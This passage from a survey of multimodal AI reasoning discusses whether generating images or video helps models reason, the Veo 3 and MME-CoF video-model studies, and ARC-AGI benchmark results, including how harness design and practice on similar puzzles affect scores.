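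It is unclear how far the gains on altered pictures extend. The test by Vo and colleagues has been public since 2025, and a developer can train a model on pictures of five-legged dogs without making it any better at checking what other pictures show. On the newer pictures by Alzahrani and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 96.9 percent of the time when the pictures were normal and 47.5 percent when they were altered. Two much smaller open models did better on the altered pictures, scoring 62.1 and 64.6 percent. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for that comparison, but switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points on average. Within most families of open models, larger versions did better. The 16 models tested did not include any of ByteDance's, which have the best published scores on the older test.

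## Does generating images or video help a model reason?

A unified model can use the picture in a question, but it can also draw its own and work from that, as people do when they sketch a room before moving the furniture. Drawing first had already helped models state a few of the invented facts they had learned only from pictures. Some researchers now make the broader claim that a drawing can be an intermediate step in reasoning. This could be true even though training on image generation did little for other abilities, because the claim is about what a model does while it answers.

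### A folded sheet of paper

A square sheet of paper is divided into four rows and four columns. Someone folds the top half down over the bottom half, then folds column 4 over column 3. In row 3, they punch a circle in column 1 and a left-pointing triangle in column 3. How many triangles will point right when the sheet is unfolded?

Undoing the folds in reverse order gives the answer. Opening the right flap copies the triangle into column 4 as a mirror image, so the copy points right. The circle stays single because it was not under the flap. Opening the top half then copies row 3 into row 2, and the triangles keep their directions because this crease is horizontal.

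| Stage | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Folded and punched | no paper | circle, blank, left triangle, no paper |
| Right flap open | no paper | circle, blank, left triangle, right triangle |
| Top half open | circle, blank, left triangle, right triangle | circle, blank, left triangle, right triangle |

The answer is two. A model that works in words has to keep track of where the paper is, which holes lie under the flap and which way each triangle points. If it leaves out the mirroring, it answers zero. A drawing of the half-open sheet shows all of this at once, so the model only has to count. But drawing the sheet correctly already requires some knowledge of how paper unfolds.

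*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles of this kind with grids of up to 8 by 8 and up to four folds. In the written format, the model records each state of the sheet in two tables, one showing where there is paper and the other showing the hole in each cell. The largest puzzles therefore need 128 entries per state, or 640 over the five states from folded to open. In the drawn format, the model inserts a picture of the partly opened sheet after each step. Without special training, Gemini 3 Pro answered 27.0 percent of the largest puzzles correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered 6.4 percent correctly.

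### When a drawing should help

Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when such pictures are useful. They treat a solution as an alternating series $r_1, o_1, r_2, o_2, \dots$, in which $r_i$ is a step of reasoning in words and $o_i$ shows the resulting state, as text or as a picture. For a question $Q$ (including its images), an answer $A$ and $H$ intermediate steps, they prove that

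$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid Q)\,\|\,p_\theta(A \mid Q)\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^{H+1} E_i^{\text{reasoning}} + \sum_{i=1}^{H} E_i^{\text{state}}$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the ideal ones $p$ and is zero when they match. The left side is the error in the final answer. The right side contains the model's errors in choosing each step and in showing each state. A model that leaves out the states makes no errors in showing them, but each step of reasoning becomes harder to learn.

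There is also a limit to how much the earlier states can help with the next step. Let $O$ be the states the model has shown so far, $S$ the true states of the paper behind them, and $C$ what the model has without them, namely the question, the original picture and its earlier steps in words. For the next step $r$, Wu and colleagues prove that

$$I(O; r \mid C) \le \min\{I(O; S),\; I(r; T)\}$$

where $T$ is the full history: every true state from the start, the question and the earlier steps. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The benefit of a drawing can't exceed what it reveals about the paper, or what the next step depends on. If the next step depends only on whether a hole is under the flap, and both cases are equally likely, then even a photorealistic drawing saves at most one bit. Extra detail only gives the model more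 to get wrong.

A corollary covers problems in which the original picture shows everything and each action has only one possible result. For these problems, showing the intermediate states brings no benefit if the model is large enough and has enough data. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why drawings don't help with mazes. But the corollary seems to apply equally to folded paper, since the question shows every fold and each unfolding has only one result. A model's drawing can only put information the model already has about the problem into a more usable form.

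The difference between mazes and paper folding must therefore have another cause, and Wu and colleagues' more promising explanation is prior knowledge. They prove that a limit on a model's error after further training rises with the mismatch between its original training data and the new task. They argue that the internet has many videos of people folding paper but few detailed descriptions of it in words, so the mismatch should be smaller for pictures than for words. This is plausible, but they did not measure the mismatch.

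### Seven tasks with and without drawings

To test this, the researchers trained BAGEL, an open unified model, on between 2,000 and about 10,700 worked solutions per task. Different versions of the solutions showed the intermediate states as pictures, wrote them out as text or left them out.

Drawings clearly helped with folding paper, following instructions to rearrange coloured blocks, and predicting which hole a bouncing ball would enter. They also helped with predicting how a stack of cubes looks from an unseen side. In paper folding, the version with drawings matched the approximate performance of the version with text tables after less than a quarter as many training examples. Further training by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, improved all the versions but did not close the gap. Without drawings, BAGEL did about as well as a vision-language model built on the same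 language model, so it was not unusually bad with words.

Some of these comparisons unfairly favour pictures, however. The blocks and ball tasks had no version with text states, because the researchers considered it too hard for a model to write exact coordinates and calculate with them. Only the version with drawings had learned from correct intermediate states, so part of its gain may come from that extra information rather than from the pictures. Paper folding and the cubes are fairer tests, but their text versions used one particular notation, and a short list of holes and their positions might have worked better than 128 table entries.

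With the cubes, the model's drawings had the right shape more than half the time, while its text versions of the same views were almost never right. But a program checked the text by matching characters, while Gemini 3 Pro compared the pictures, possibly more leniently. And about half the problems required only the mirror image of a view already in the question. The advantage in final answers was about 10 percent for stacks larger than any in training.

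The only task with real photographs showed rooms from two positions. The model could draw what the camera would show if it turned or moved, then use the drawing to answer.

| Relation in the question | Without drawings (%) | With drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and object | 46.5 | 60.9 |
| Camera and region | 37.3 | 54.4 |
| Two camera positions | 33.1 | 29.6 |
| Two objects | 31.2 | 29.5 |
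| Two regions | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Object and region | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| All questions | 34.8 | 38.4 |

Drawings helped a great deal with questions about what lies in which direction from the camera, which turning the camera answers directly. On all other questions, they made no difference or made results slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to blurred or corrupted drawings and the model's poor grasp of directions, and they expect stronger models to do better.

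Drawing did not notably improve results in mazes or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The version that did best on mazes wrote down no positions. To find out how it solved them, the researchers replaced the coordinates in its solutions with placeholders and trained a small classifier to read the current position from the network's internal state. The classifier was right almost every time, compared with about one time in five for a network with random weights. The model evidently kept track of its position without writing or drawing it.

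It is less clear whether the model relies on its drawings. In one published example, it drew the unfolding correctly but described the mirroring wrongly in the accompanying text, which resembles modal aphasia. A direct test would be to replace a drawing with a wrong one halfway through and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Wu and colleagues did not do this, but the large gains make it unlikely that the drawings play no part in the model's answers.

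Earlier studies were much less encouraging. Wu and colleagues report that two benchmarks, RealUnify and Uni-MMMU, gave mixed results, and that a third, ROVER, often found little gain or even a loss from drawing. Those studies tested models as released, and no open model had been built to mix words and drawings in its reasoning. The new results come from models trained to draw for the specific task. They show that visual knowledge can contribute something a model has trouble putting into words, which is evidence against attributing its reasoning to language alone. They don't show that a model can recognise when an unfamiliar problem calls for a sketch.

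### Veo 3 and the chain of frames

In a video, every frame can serve as an intermediate state. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, call this a "chain of frames", by analogy with a language model's chain of written reasoning steps. They gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and an instruction such as "The robot drives to the blue area", then examined the eight-second video it produced.

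A Google DeepMind team tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each, and judged the videos itself. The model had no special training for any of the tasks.

| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Remove the blur from a photograph | 12 |
| Have two robot hands open a jar | 12 |
| Get a walnut out of an aquarium with a tool | 11 |
| The same, without anything passing through the glass | 1 |
| Fill in a small Sudoku | 8 |
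| Drive a robot to a blue area | 7 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that a model has an ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. The first standard is generous but defensible, because a random path would almost never lead a mouse through a maze, so even two successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be chance. But if a child popped the bubbles in order only once in twelve attempts, we wouldn't say the child could count.

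The range of tasks Veo 3 can do is the more impressive finding. Researchers used to build separate programs for finding edges, outlining objects and removing noise, and Veo 3 does all of these on request. Taking the best of ten attempts, it scored 0.77 at finding edges, compared with 0.90 for a specialised program. It outlined objects about as well as Google's image editor Nano Banana, scoring 0.74 against 0.73, but its score fell to 0.66 when the team asked for a white background instead of a green one. The team suspects that green worked better because so many videos use green screens. If so, the skill depends partly on a pattern in the training data, even though nobody trained the model for the task.

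The best evidence for reasoning comes from mazes. A red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall, and a program checked its path. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts. Its predecessor Veo 2, announced five months earlier, solved 14 percent. But if attempts are independent, a model could reach 78 percent while succeeding only about one time in seven on a single try.

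Allowing the same ten attempts matters even more in a counting task, where Veo had to line up between one and nine animals. Veo 3 got the number right in at least one of ten attempts up to 93 percent of the time. But random guessing would do so 69 percent of the time ($1 - (8/9)^{10}$), and Veo 2 did no better than that.

The wording of the request also made a large difference. Veo 3 had to complete coloured grids so that the right half mirrored the left. With random patterns, it got 68 percent right when the instruction began "Instantly reflect this pattern", and 4 percent with another reasonable wording. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are lower bounds, since a better prompt might exist. A sceptic could reply that a model this sensitive to wording doesn't have a firm grasp of symmetry. In a separate test of visual analogies, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but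 did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. It often reflected the object across the wrong axis, which would also cause errors in paper folding.

Wiedemer and colleagues think mazes show that it helps to solve visual problems visually. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answers in text, beat Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as characters but fell behind on 9-by-9 mazes and struggled with pictures of mazes. A newer model's result weakens this argument. Gemini 3 Flash solved 73.9 percent of pictured 5-by-5 mazes in tests by Wu and colleagues by listing the points along the route, without drawing anything. The comparison is rough because the two sets of mazes looked different, though they came from the same software. GPT-5.1 scored 0.6 percent on the same mazes as Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because the task required exact coordinates.

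### A language model in front of the video model

Google's service has a language model rewrite each request before Veo receives it, which complicates all the Veo results. The Sudoku had only three empty cells, so a language model that could see the puzzle might have solved it and asked for a video of a cursor entering a 3, a 4 and a 1 in the right places. Veo would then have only drawn digits that the language model had worked out. Wiedemer and colleagues think the Sudoku solution probably came from the language model, and they treat the whole system as a single black box.

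The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the more important tasks, and it could not reliably solve the robot navigation, the mazes or the symmetry puzzles when given only the picture. That makes it unlikely that the rewriter solved these tasks alone, but it may still have helped. Veo 3 was not reliable either, so even a partial hint from an unreliable rewriter, such as "the circle first moves down", could raise the success rate. Running Veo 3 with the rewriter switched off would be the cleanest test. The problem hardly arises for tasks like removing blur, because no description in words could contain the missing detail.

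### Smooth videos with wrong answers

About a month after the Veo study, another team gave video models a harder test in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The test, called MME-CoF, has 59 problems in twelve categories, including geometry, physics, charts, counting and medical images. Six video models produced six videos for each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the videos from 0 to 4.

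Every model averaged below 2. OpenAI's Sora 2 did best with 1.72, the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45, and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came last with 0.64. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for keeping the picture stable but only 0.59 for following the instructions.

Guo and colleagues conclude from these failures that the models tend to produce what looks plausible rather than what is correct, and that they are "not yet reliable as standalone zero-shot reasoners". Veo 3, for example, could follow a short path with few branches but took wrong turns on longer ones. When it had to connect points in a given order, it sometimes drew a pleasing symmetrical figure instead. When asked to turn an object within a flat picture, it often rotated the object in three dimensions. In one kitchen scene, it produced a new cucumber instead of moving the one already there.

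The scores are a rough measure of reasoning, however, and the examples of failure are more convincing than the averages. Gemini graded the videos on how well they followed the instructions, how smooth and stable they were, whether they preserved the important objects and whether they stayed focused on the right part of the scene. It gave no grade simply for reaching the right answer, so a correct solution could lose points for a wandering camera. Each category also had only about five problems, so the rankings within categories mean little.

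The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues test whether a video model can ever solve a problem, often with ten attempts and a carefully chosen prompt, while Guo and colleagues test how well it usually does. Both studies used 2025 models, and Veo improved so much in half a year that the results are a poor guide to what video models can do in late 2026. Robert Geirhos, who worked on the Wiedemer study, writes in the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues that later work has confirmed and extended the study's findings in other models, including open ones.

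### Drawing compared with calling a tool

In many other systems, a language model calls a program that crops a photograph, rotates it or draws a line on it, and the model then processes the result. The program makes the new image by editing the photograph, whereas a model that generates an intermediate picture produces the contents itself. The two methods may look identical from outside, because in both cases a new image appears partway through the answer.

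Suppose a model is asked about a faint shadow in a chest X-ray. It can choose the relevant region and use a cropping tool to enlarge it. The tool copies the image's pixels, so it can't add a shadow that wasn't there. If the model generates the close-up instead, it predicts the pixels, and the result can differ from the X-ray. When Guo and colleagues prompted Veo 3 to zoom in on medical images, it distorted the organs.

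Cropping can't help with the folded paper, because no existing picture shows the half-open sheet. A program written to simulate folding could draw the sheet without error, but it would rely on the programmer's knowledge of how paper unfolds. BAGEL can draw it only if that knowledge is in the model. By Chollet's standard, this makes BAGEL's drawing better evidence of generality, although its ability comes partly from the thousands of worked solutions in its training data. The simulator is still the better choice for someone who only wants the right answer.

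A language model can also call a separate image generator, as GPT-6 Astra does. The picture then draws on what the generator learned in training rather than what the language model learned. Guo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for video models, which they think could serve as visual engines alongside dedicated reasoning models. Wu and colleagues began with a similar split, making their worked solutions for the room photographs with a system that called a trained copy of BAGEL to draw new views. They then trained a single model to do both the reasoning and the drawing.

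### Could video models do for vision what language models did for text?

Geirhos thinks generating video could help a model reason. He draws an analogy with language processing, where one large model trained to continue text from the web replaced separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions. Video models are also large, trained on web-scale data and designed to generate what comes next. He chooses video because it is the most general visual format, with a still image as a special case.

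He prefers models that generate because networks learn the easiest solution that satisfies their training goal, so the goal has to be hard. A classifier can recognize a cow from the grass around it, but a generator has to produce the cow as well, with the right shape, lighting and shadow. On this view, generating video leaves much less room for shortcuts. Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University reports a related finding in the same white paper. On small artificial tasks, models trained by diffusion, or to predict several tokens together, produced more varied and original solutions than models trained to predict one token at a time.

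A hard training goal is not necessarily the right one. A generator's training penalises errors across the whole picture, but the part that decides whether an answer is correct may be tiny. In a maze video of 1280 by 720 pixels, a circle 40 pixels wide covers about 0.1 percent of the frame. If the circle passes through a wall, the solution is wrong, but the penalty is small because nearly everything else in the video can still be perfect. A model might therefore take the shortcut of making videos look right without solving the problem. This would explain why Veo 3's video of a walnut being retrieved looked so convincing even though something passed through the glass.

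Geirhos's side can reasonably reply that the same is true of text. One wrong digit is a small part of a page, yet language models learned arithmetic as they grew and as developers trained them further on problems with checkable answers. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model before that further training. Video models could be trained in a similar way, with a program that checks for illegal moves providing the reward. But people also write down their reasoning in proofs, code and explanations, and in the experiments described earlier, text of that kind improved even models' visual reasoning. Video mostly shows what happened and seldom why somebody chose one move over another. Video models may therefore need more deliberate training for reasoning than language models did, and a task learned that way is weaker evidence of generality than one learned without such training.

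Even if all of this works, Yuki Asano's objection that visual systems stop learning after release still applies. A model that had solved a thousand mazes would approach the next one the same way it approached the first. Asano accepts that current video models are powerful, general modules for perception, but notes that they learn from clips that somebody has already collected, cut up and shuffled. He wants a system that detects when it sees something new and decides what to change in itself in response.

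## Do multimodal models solve unfamiliar problems?

Asano's objection concerns what a model learns after release, but even a model that no longer changes can be given a problem unlike any in its training. Such problems are useful tests because a model can't solve them from memory. If a model answers that 14 plus 23 is 37, it may have added the numbers or recalled a sum that appears all over the internet. If it correctly adds two random forty-digit numbers, it must have some method of adding, because almost certainly nobody has written that sum down.

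Chollet published the ARC puzzles alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The puzzles test abstraction by requiring a person or model to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a case that looks different.

### Three coloured bars

An ARC-style puzzle shows a few small grids before and after some change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In this invented example, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

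| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 4 4 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 3 3 0 | 3 3 3 0 | 4 4 4 4 | 4 4 4 4 | 0 2 0 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 2 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 |

Most people would probably conclude that the top and bottom bars disappear and the middle one stays. In the new grid, that leaves only the red cell in row 2. But two shortcuts, "keep the longest bar" and "keep the colour with the highest number", also happen to fit both examples. Either would wrongly keep the yellow bar in the new grid.

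If the new grid had also contained a long yellow bar in the middle, all three rules would have given the right answer, and nobody could have told which one the solver used. A solver would find the rule about numbers only if it received the colours as numbers, since yellow is not "higher" than red in a picture.

### What the three versions of ARC-AGI require

ARC Prize describes all three versions of its test in the launch paper for the latest one, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

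| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, with several steps or rules, or symbols to interpret | Play an unknown game without instructions |
| Grid | Up to 30 by 30 cells, 10 colours | The same | 64 by 64 cells, 16 colours |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

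The puzzles require basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside, but no factual knowledge. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal.

People take these tests by looking at coloured grids, while models nearly always receive rows of numbers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that almost all published ARC results rest on this text format. In ARC-AGI-3, models likewise receive each frame of a game as a grid of integers from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's documentation. ARC Prize also tests models that can't process images. A high score is therefore not direct evidence that a model can interpret images or combine vision with language.

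On ARC-AGI-1, the best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by brute-force search, and a deep-learning system reached 53.5 percent in 2024. According to Beger and colleagues, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76 percent at low effort and 88 percent at high effort, on a different set of hidden puzzles. ARC Prize attributes this jump to models working through a problem before they answer. Its launch paper reports that even the newest language models do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without this step.

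On ARC-AGI-2, which was harder, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. It was a small model that an Nvidia team trained partly on synthetic data. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top systems that year repeatedly proposed a solution, checked it and revised it. However, competitors had limited computing power, and *ARC-AGI-3* cites the progress of commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that those models now excel at reasoning.

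### The same puzzles in numbers and in pictures

Beger and colleagues tested how much the format matters by giving three leading models of 2025 the same 480 puzzles both as numbers and as images. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1 organised around 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different". In some runs, the models could write and run Python programs.

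| | Numbers (%) | Images (%) | Numbers, with Python (%) | Images, with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested | not tested |

Guessing a whole grid almost never works, so $D$, the measure of dependence used earlier, is 0.93 for o3 without Python and 0.61 with it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had already reported that the first version of GPT-4 with vision did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

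A score of 5 percent understates how well the models can reason about pictures, because they sometimes found a puzzle's rule but produced the wrong grid. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words, and judged by hand whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object one cell off, and any error makes a grid count as wrong. A model that gets each cell right 99 percent of the time, independently, would complete a grid of 100 cells without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

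With numbers, checking the rules had the opposite effect. About 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples through an unintended pattern. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, as with the coloured bars. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This worked in all the examples but failed on the new grid.

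Of the rules that people gave with correct grids, about 7 percent were unintended and another 19 percent were too unclear to classify. If all the unclear rules were unintended, people would have relied on unintended rules about as often as o3, but that seems unlikely. People also saw colours rather than numbers, which ruled out one kind of shortcut. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested people on the numbers. They reply that, however people would do on that test, a high score doesn't show that a model abstracts the way humans do.

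It is also risky to read much into any single puzzle. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles, the rule a model gave fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. Over all its runs, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 86 percent of the puzzles given as numbers and 59 percent of those given as images. So the format affected o3's grasp of the rule as well as its accuracy in filling in cells, though misreading an image can also keep a model from finding the rule. These models are now old, and the gap between formats may well be smaller for newer ones, given how quickly it has narrowed on other tests.

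### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs to learn and finish an unfamiliar game. If a model takes $a$ actions to complete a level and $h$ is roughly the median for people who completed it, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as long on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

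$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 0.25$$

At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the games that ARC Prize holds back for testing, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent. The models had learned very little about the games, although the scoring formula makes their results look a little worse than they are. A model that finished the easy first level of every game with 3.7 times as many actions as people, and got no further, would also score 0.5 percent.

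Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent. Comparing this with an average person's score is hard because the baseline excludes people who never finish a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent. But that estimate is for the public games, and ARC Prize has been inconsistent about whether those are easier or harder than the hidden ones.

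### Why the same model scored 99.9 percent

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on the same hidden games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and returns its move to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing a long conversation. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of the conversation when they become too long.

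| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8 percent. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could look back at most 42 full frames. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

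The bottom row of the table suggests that how the history is handled matters at least as much as the saved reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have little or no hidden reasoning to save, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement.

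Which score better reflects the model's ability depends on what we count as the model. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and a neutral interface is the fairer way to compare companies. But the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person with only a notepad for memory would do worse too, and we would hardly conclude that they were less intelligent. The Provider Adapter also contains no advice about the games, which earlier harnesses sometimes did. In the launch paper, a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a different one.

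On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. Scores were near zero in March, and by September it was clear that sceptics had been wrong to cite them as a sign of a lasting barrier.

The efficiency is only in the number of actions, though. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing. The score also doesn't account for how much training a model needed before it played the games, which Chollet's definition would include.

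ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals and leave out most of the real world's complexity. This position is reasonable, and ARC Prize took it before any model did well. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had made a similar objection to ARC-AGI-1, where every puzzle has a single correct solution and the solver must find the simplest rule. Many problems outside the test have neither feature.

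### Familiar parts in new combinations

Problems can also be new in a weaker sense, when they combine familiar parts in a new way. Someone who knows what a lightbulb and a plant are should be able to tell "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" from "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". In Winoground, a 2022 test, models had to match pairs of captions like these, with the same words in a different order, to two pictures. The vision-language models of the time did little better than guessing. They could recognise the objects but mostly failed to account for how the sentence related them.

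*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations using grids rather than photographs. A program assembles each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. One layout has a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it. In one puzzle, the task is to select whatever is inside the rectangle and recolour it green. Another puzzle keeps the action but selects whatever is above some object. The researchers used the program to make 1,600 puzzles, checked them by hand and gave them to openly available models as rows of numbers.

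The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the grids. It did best on puzzles about the centre of something (83.3 percent) and worst on counting (33.3 percent). Each puzzle had ten new grids to solve, compared with three in the original ConceptARC, so a rule that works only by luck is more likely to fail. Every model solved all ten grids in less than 24 percent of the puzzles.

This could mean that the models often use shortcuts that work on some grids and not on others, but occasional mistakes in applying the right rule would have a similar effect. A model that finds the right rule and applies it correctly 95 percent of the time would complete all ten grids for only 60 percent of the puzzles whose rule it finds. If the best model's errors were spread evenly over all the puzzles, however, it would complete only about 1 percent of them. It completes more than that, so it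 evidently handles some rules well and others poorly.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal states on different puzzles. The states clustered by action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles looked quite different. They clustered much less by the concepts the designers intended. For example, "recolour what is inside" would tend to be closer to "recolour what is above" than to "remove what is inside". The models had therefore formed abstractions of a kind, but not the ones a person would use to sort the puzzles. An independent annotator could name the intended concept for 97 percent of the puzzles.

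All these combinations have one right answer. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Aditi Raghunathan describes the more demanding ability to find an unexpected but meaningful connection between familiar things. To test for it, she would want several solutions that differ from one another and from anything in the training data, which a grid puzzle with a single solution can't provide.

### How much comes from practice?

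A puzzle may be new to a model even though its type is very familiar. The launch paper describes how a company could bring this about by having a model invent and solve more puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, training the model on the successful reasoning, and repeating the process. After millions of puzzles, most hidden ones will closely resemble at least one from training.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark, whether or not the companies intended it. In one test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colour codes of the ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained no reference to ARC or to colours.

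Beger and colleagues tested how much this familiarity helps by replacing the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles ($D$ = 0.18) and from 23 to 15 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles ($D$ = 0.34). The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and part of the drop may have another cause, since models have more practice with tables of digits than with rows of punctuation marks. GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy, so practice with the format explains some of its score but probably not most of it.

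The swap can't detect practice with the rules themselves. Networks trained only on grid puzzles offer some evidence of what such practice can achieve. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won an award from ARC Prize, has just 7 million parameters. It solves about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a network of this type from scratch on their generated puzzles, it got 7.4 percent of the new grids right. Practice on grids alone can thus produce a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 without anything resembling general intelligence, although it yields much lower scores on the other two sets.

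For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made it harder to practice for the test. The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games and compared their own games with one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. The hidden games also use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. These measures don't stop a company from building thousands of other grid games and training a model on them. ARC Prize does not discuss whether OpenAI did this in its report on Astra.

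If OpenAI did, the result would be less valuable but would still matter, because a model that practises on many games and then masters unfamiliar ones has learned how to explore and how to guess a goal. That could be what Chollet calls broad generalisation, though only within small grid games. An easy way to test this limit would be to change the numbers that represent the colours, or the shape of the grid, and measure how far the score falls.

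### Reasoning in text or several modalities?

Multimodal models can solve unfamiliar problems, but these results give little reason to think that multimodality is why. The models received the grids as numbers, and the big improvement on ARC-AGI-1 came when they learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which handles only text, got 45.4 percent of the grids right in the tests by Mondorf and colleagues. The two models that beat it, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, accept images, but they are also newer and differ in many other ways.

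Astra's notes suggest the same thing. According to ARC Prize, it recorded each game's objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand of its own. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A person would probably picture the board, but Astra seems to have solved spatial problems by translating them into something like algebra, a skill it would be expected to learn from training on code and mathematics.

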